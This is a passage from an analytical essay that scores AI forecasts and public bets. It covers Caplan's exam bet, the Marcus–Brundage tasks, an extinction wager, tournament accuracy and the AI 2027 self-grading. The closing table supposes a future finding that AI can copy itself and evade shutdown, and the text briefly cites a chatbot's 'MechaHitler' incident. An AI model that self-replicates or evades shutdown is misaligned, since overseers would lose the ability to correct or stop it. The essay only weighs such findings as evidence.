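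Losing a bet can also prove little. After Tyler Cowen lost a bet about unemployment to Bryan Caplan, a reader of Caplan (2016) pointed out that the bet made sense for Cowen if he thought he had more than a 9 percent chance of being right. Anyone who bets at such odds should expect to lose most of the time.

### Caplan's midterms

Caplan made a bet on AI in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labor economics exam. He wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI and later at Mechanize, bet him $500 at even odds that an AI would do far better by January 30, 2029.

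By that date, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett paid his $500 in advance, with an allowance for expected inflation. He can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace an exam if it was flawed or graded unfairly. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off.

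About three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, an A, as Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50 percent chance of an A, the chance of at least five A's in six would be 7 in 64, or 11 percent. After seeing the result, Caplan put Barnett's chance of winning at 85 to 90 percent. Moving from 11 percent to that range implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 50 to 70. But an AI that does well on one exam will tend to do well on the others, so Caplan's earlier expectation probably gave Barnett a better chance than 11 percent, which would make the real ratio smaller.

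Caplan first suspected that the model had seen his published answers during training. He then gave it an exam from a new course, and it got the highest score in the class, according to his *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. He wrote that base rates had failed him. He didn't concede the $500, though, and the bet still seems to be open.

One of Caplan's readers observed that a critic who predicts that every new technology will disappoint could be right 95 times in 100 and still be wrong about all five that matter. Another doubted that exam results reveal much about useful work. Barnett is therefore likely to win the bet without settling whether AI will transform the economy. But Caplan had used the D as evidence for his doubts, so the A had to count against them.

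### Marcus, Brundage and ten tasks

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a more ambitious bet on December 30, 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed in advance, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, that that result would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

- Four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
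- Two require an expert, who would have to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.
- Four would test the most capable people: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

To win, Brundage needs AI to succeed at two or more of the four hardest tasks. A panel of judges will decide, and may count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has built a system for it. Marcus and Brundage suggest limits of about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. After a mathematician raised concerns about the proof task, they narrowed it to proofs that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries. That made the task easier, but they announced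 the change years before the deadline.

Marcus would donate $2,000 if he lost and Brundage would donate $20,000, so Brundage breaks even if AI has a 91 percent chance of succeeding (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Marcus could reasonably accept the bet even if he thought that chance was 90 percent. They later added a warning that readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds. Both men promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Someone who bet insincerely on these terms would therefore risk mostly embarrassment, which may matter more than $2,000 to people who argue about AI in public.

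The bet is still running, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance. That figure is almost two years old and a poor guide to his current chances. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which let readers check his judgment before the bet's deadline.

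### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017, Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI outside human control would not end the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100 in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect after human extinction. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if ordinary biological people are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. The bet is still open.

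If *p* is the probability that the world ends in this way, Caplan's expected return equals his payment when

200 × (1 − *p*) = 100, so *p* = 50 percent

That break-even probability ignores interest, and Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years. If Caplan could have earned 2 percent a year above inflation, his $100 would have grown to about $129, and the break-even probability would be 35 percent. At 5.5 percent, his money would have doubled without the bet, and the break-even probability would be zero. Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and another reader worried that Yudkowsky might not repay it.

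Even 35 percent would be a poor guess at what Yudkowsky believed. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he had jokingly tried to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on humanity's survival. He stressed that the wager was not necessarily a strong statement of his beliefs. A sincere bettor can also have other motives. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar €10,000 bet, running to the end of 2027, which its author sought so as to give more money to animal welfare.

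Caplan's record should impress readers less than it impressed Yudkowsky. He had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted the exam bet, according to Barnett in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. A person who accepts only bets he is 97 percent sure to win has about an even chance of winning 24 in a row. Such a streak requires good judgment about which bets to accept, but it is weak evidence of how well he would do on harder questions.

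If humanity survives until 2030, Caplan will get his $200, but the main dispute will hardly change. A forecaster who puts extinction by AI before 2100 at 20 percent, with only 2 of those percentage points before 2030, should then lower her estimate to 18 ÷ 98, or a little over 18 percent. An older wager addresses the disagreement more directly. A reader of Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000 if someone builds a superintelligence that isn't aligned and the world survives it.

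### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 persuasion tournament gives a larger record than any bet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The experts did better on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
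|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts' average probability was 24.6 percent and the superforecasters' was 9.7 percent, a ratio of about 2.5 in the experts' favor. This is more sensible than the ratio of about 65 from multiplying the four ratios between the columns, because multiplying them treats four measures of much the same progress as independent.

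The superforecasters' expectation of slow change was more accurate for climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, while the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, though both groups expected far too much. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

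Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-range risks, so readers can't use the scores to tell whether those who feared extinction or those who dismissed it judged the risk better. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range risks, or the 38 questions, many of them not about AI, may be too few to reveal a connection.

A later survey of people much closer to the AI safety community had a similar result. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most AI benchmarks. However, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was about $30 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of about three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's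 top problem. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one count, the institute listed 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy among the experts, so not all of the experts build AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that its panel made in April and May 2026. The median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. These dates are late partly because the definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly not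 physical.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, the panel also raised its forecasts of AI's effect on society by 2040. One upward revision can be an honest response to surprising news, but upward revisions every year would suggest that the panel keeps adjusting too little.

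Experts who underestimate test scores aren't necessarily wrong about AGI by the same amount. They may correctly expect a system to beat people on every test long before it can replace a good lawyer or manager. The benchmark results justify moving the 2050 date for AGI earlier, but don't show how much earlier.

### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own scenario with events. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most predictions without numbers were on schedule. The scenario predicted that a leading AI would score 85 percent on a software-fixing test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

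Authors who grade themselves have an obvious reason to be lenient. The group averaged by category because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, and this gave a lower figure than the 75 percent it would have got by averaging the individual predictions. It also marked itself down heavily on how much AI speeds up software research. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a lower estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began.

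By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the actual pace to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's, with 75 percent as a working figure. At 75 percent, an event that the scenario placed 18 months after publication would take 24. Some of the increase may have come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the count. The scenario also had China combining its AI projects under state direction by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen. The largest numerical miss was on public attention to AI. The group wondered afterward whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed more prominent than the survey showed. That may be true, but because the prediction named a survey, readers can see that it missed and that the group questioned the measure only afterward.

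The grades also don't measure how well the authors assigned probabilities. Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had accepted a less probable story to make it specific and detailed. The scenario's schedule followed Kokotajlo's early median, while Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so events that run slower than the scenario could support his forecast.

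### Which observations would separate the camps

Most of this record concerns how fast AI improves, so a good score is only slight evidence of good judgment about catastrophe, as is Alexander's success in predicting what larger models would do. One of the few 2025 predictions in AI 2027 about behavior was arguably too optimistic. The scenario said that extreme incidents like those of 2023 and 2024 would stop in ordinary use, but its authors listed a chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample.

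People can disagree about what even a clear result means. Because people disagree about how far automated AI research would transform the economy, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical test results. The observations below vary in usefulness, and the probabilities come from people on each side.

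| Later observation | People who expect more from AI | People who expect less | What it would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on most of today's benchmarks within a few years | Expect it | Expect it | Neither camp |
| People are still alive on January 1, 2030 | Mostly expect it | Expect it | Only forecasts of very early extinction |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 9 percent (tournament experts) | 1 percent (superforecasters) | Speed |
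| American output per person grows 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033 | Above 20 percent (MacAskill's side) | Below 20 percent (Moll's side) | Economic effect |
| METR or a similar group finds by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | 31.5 percent (Yael) | 15 percent (Blake) | Danger |

One outcome can be much stronger evidence than the other. If Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists, the odds favoring the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' rise by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, the odds shift toward the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. A skeptic who cited his silence as a victory would be greatly overstating the evidence.

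The METR finding is the only one in the table that bears directly on whether AI could escape human control, and even it would not show whether a system able to evade shutdown would try to. Since the finding would barely change Blake's view, someone would have to ask him which observation would change it, and write down his answer before anyone knows the result.
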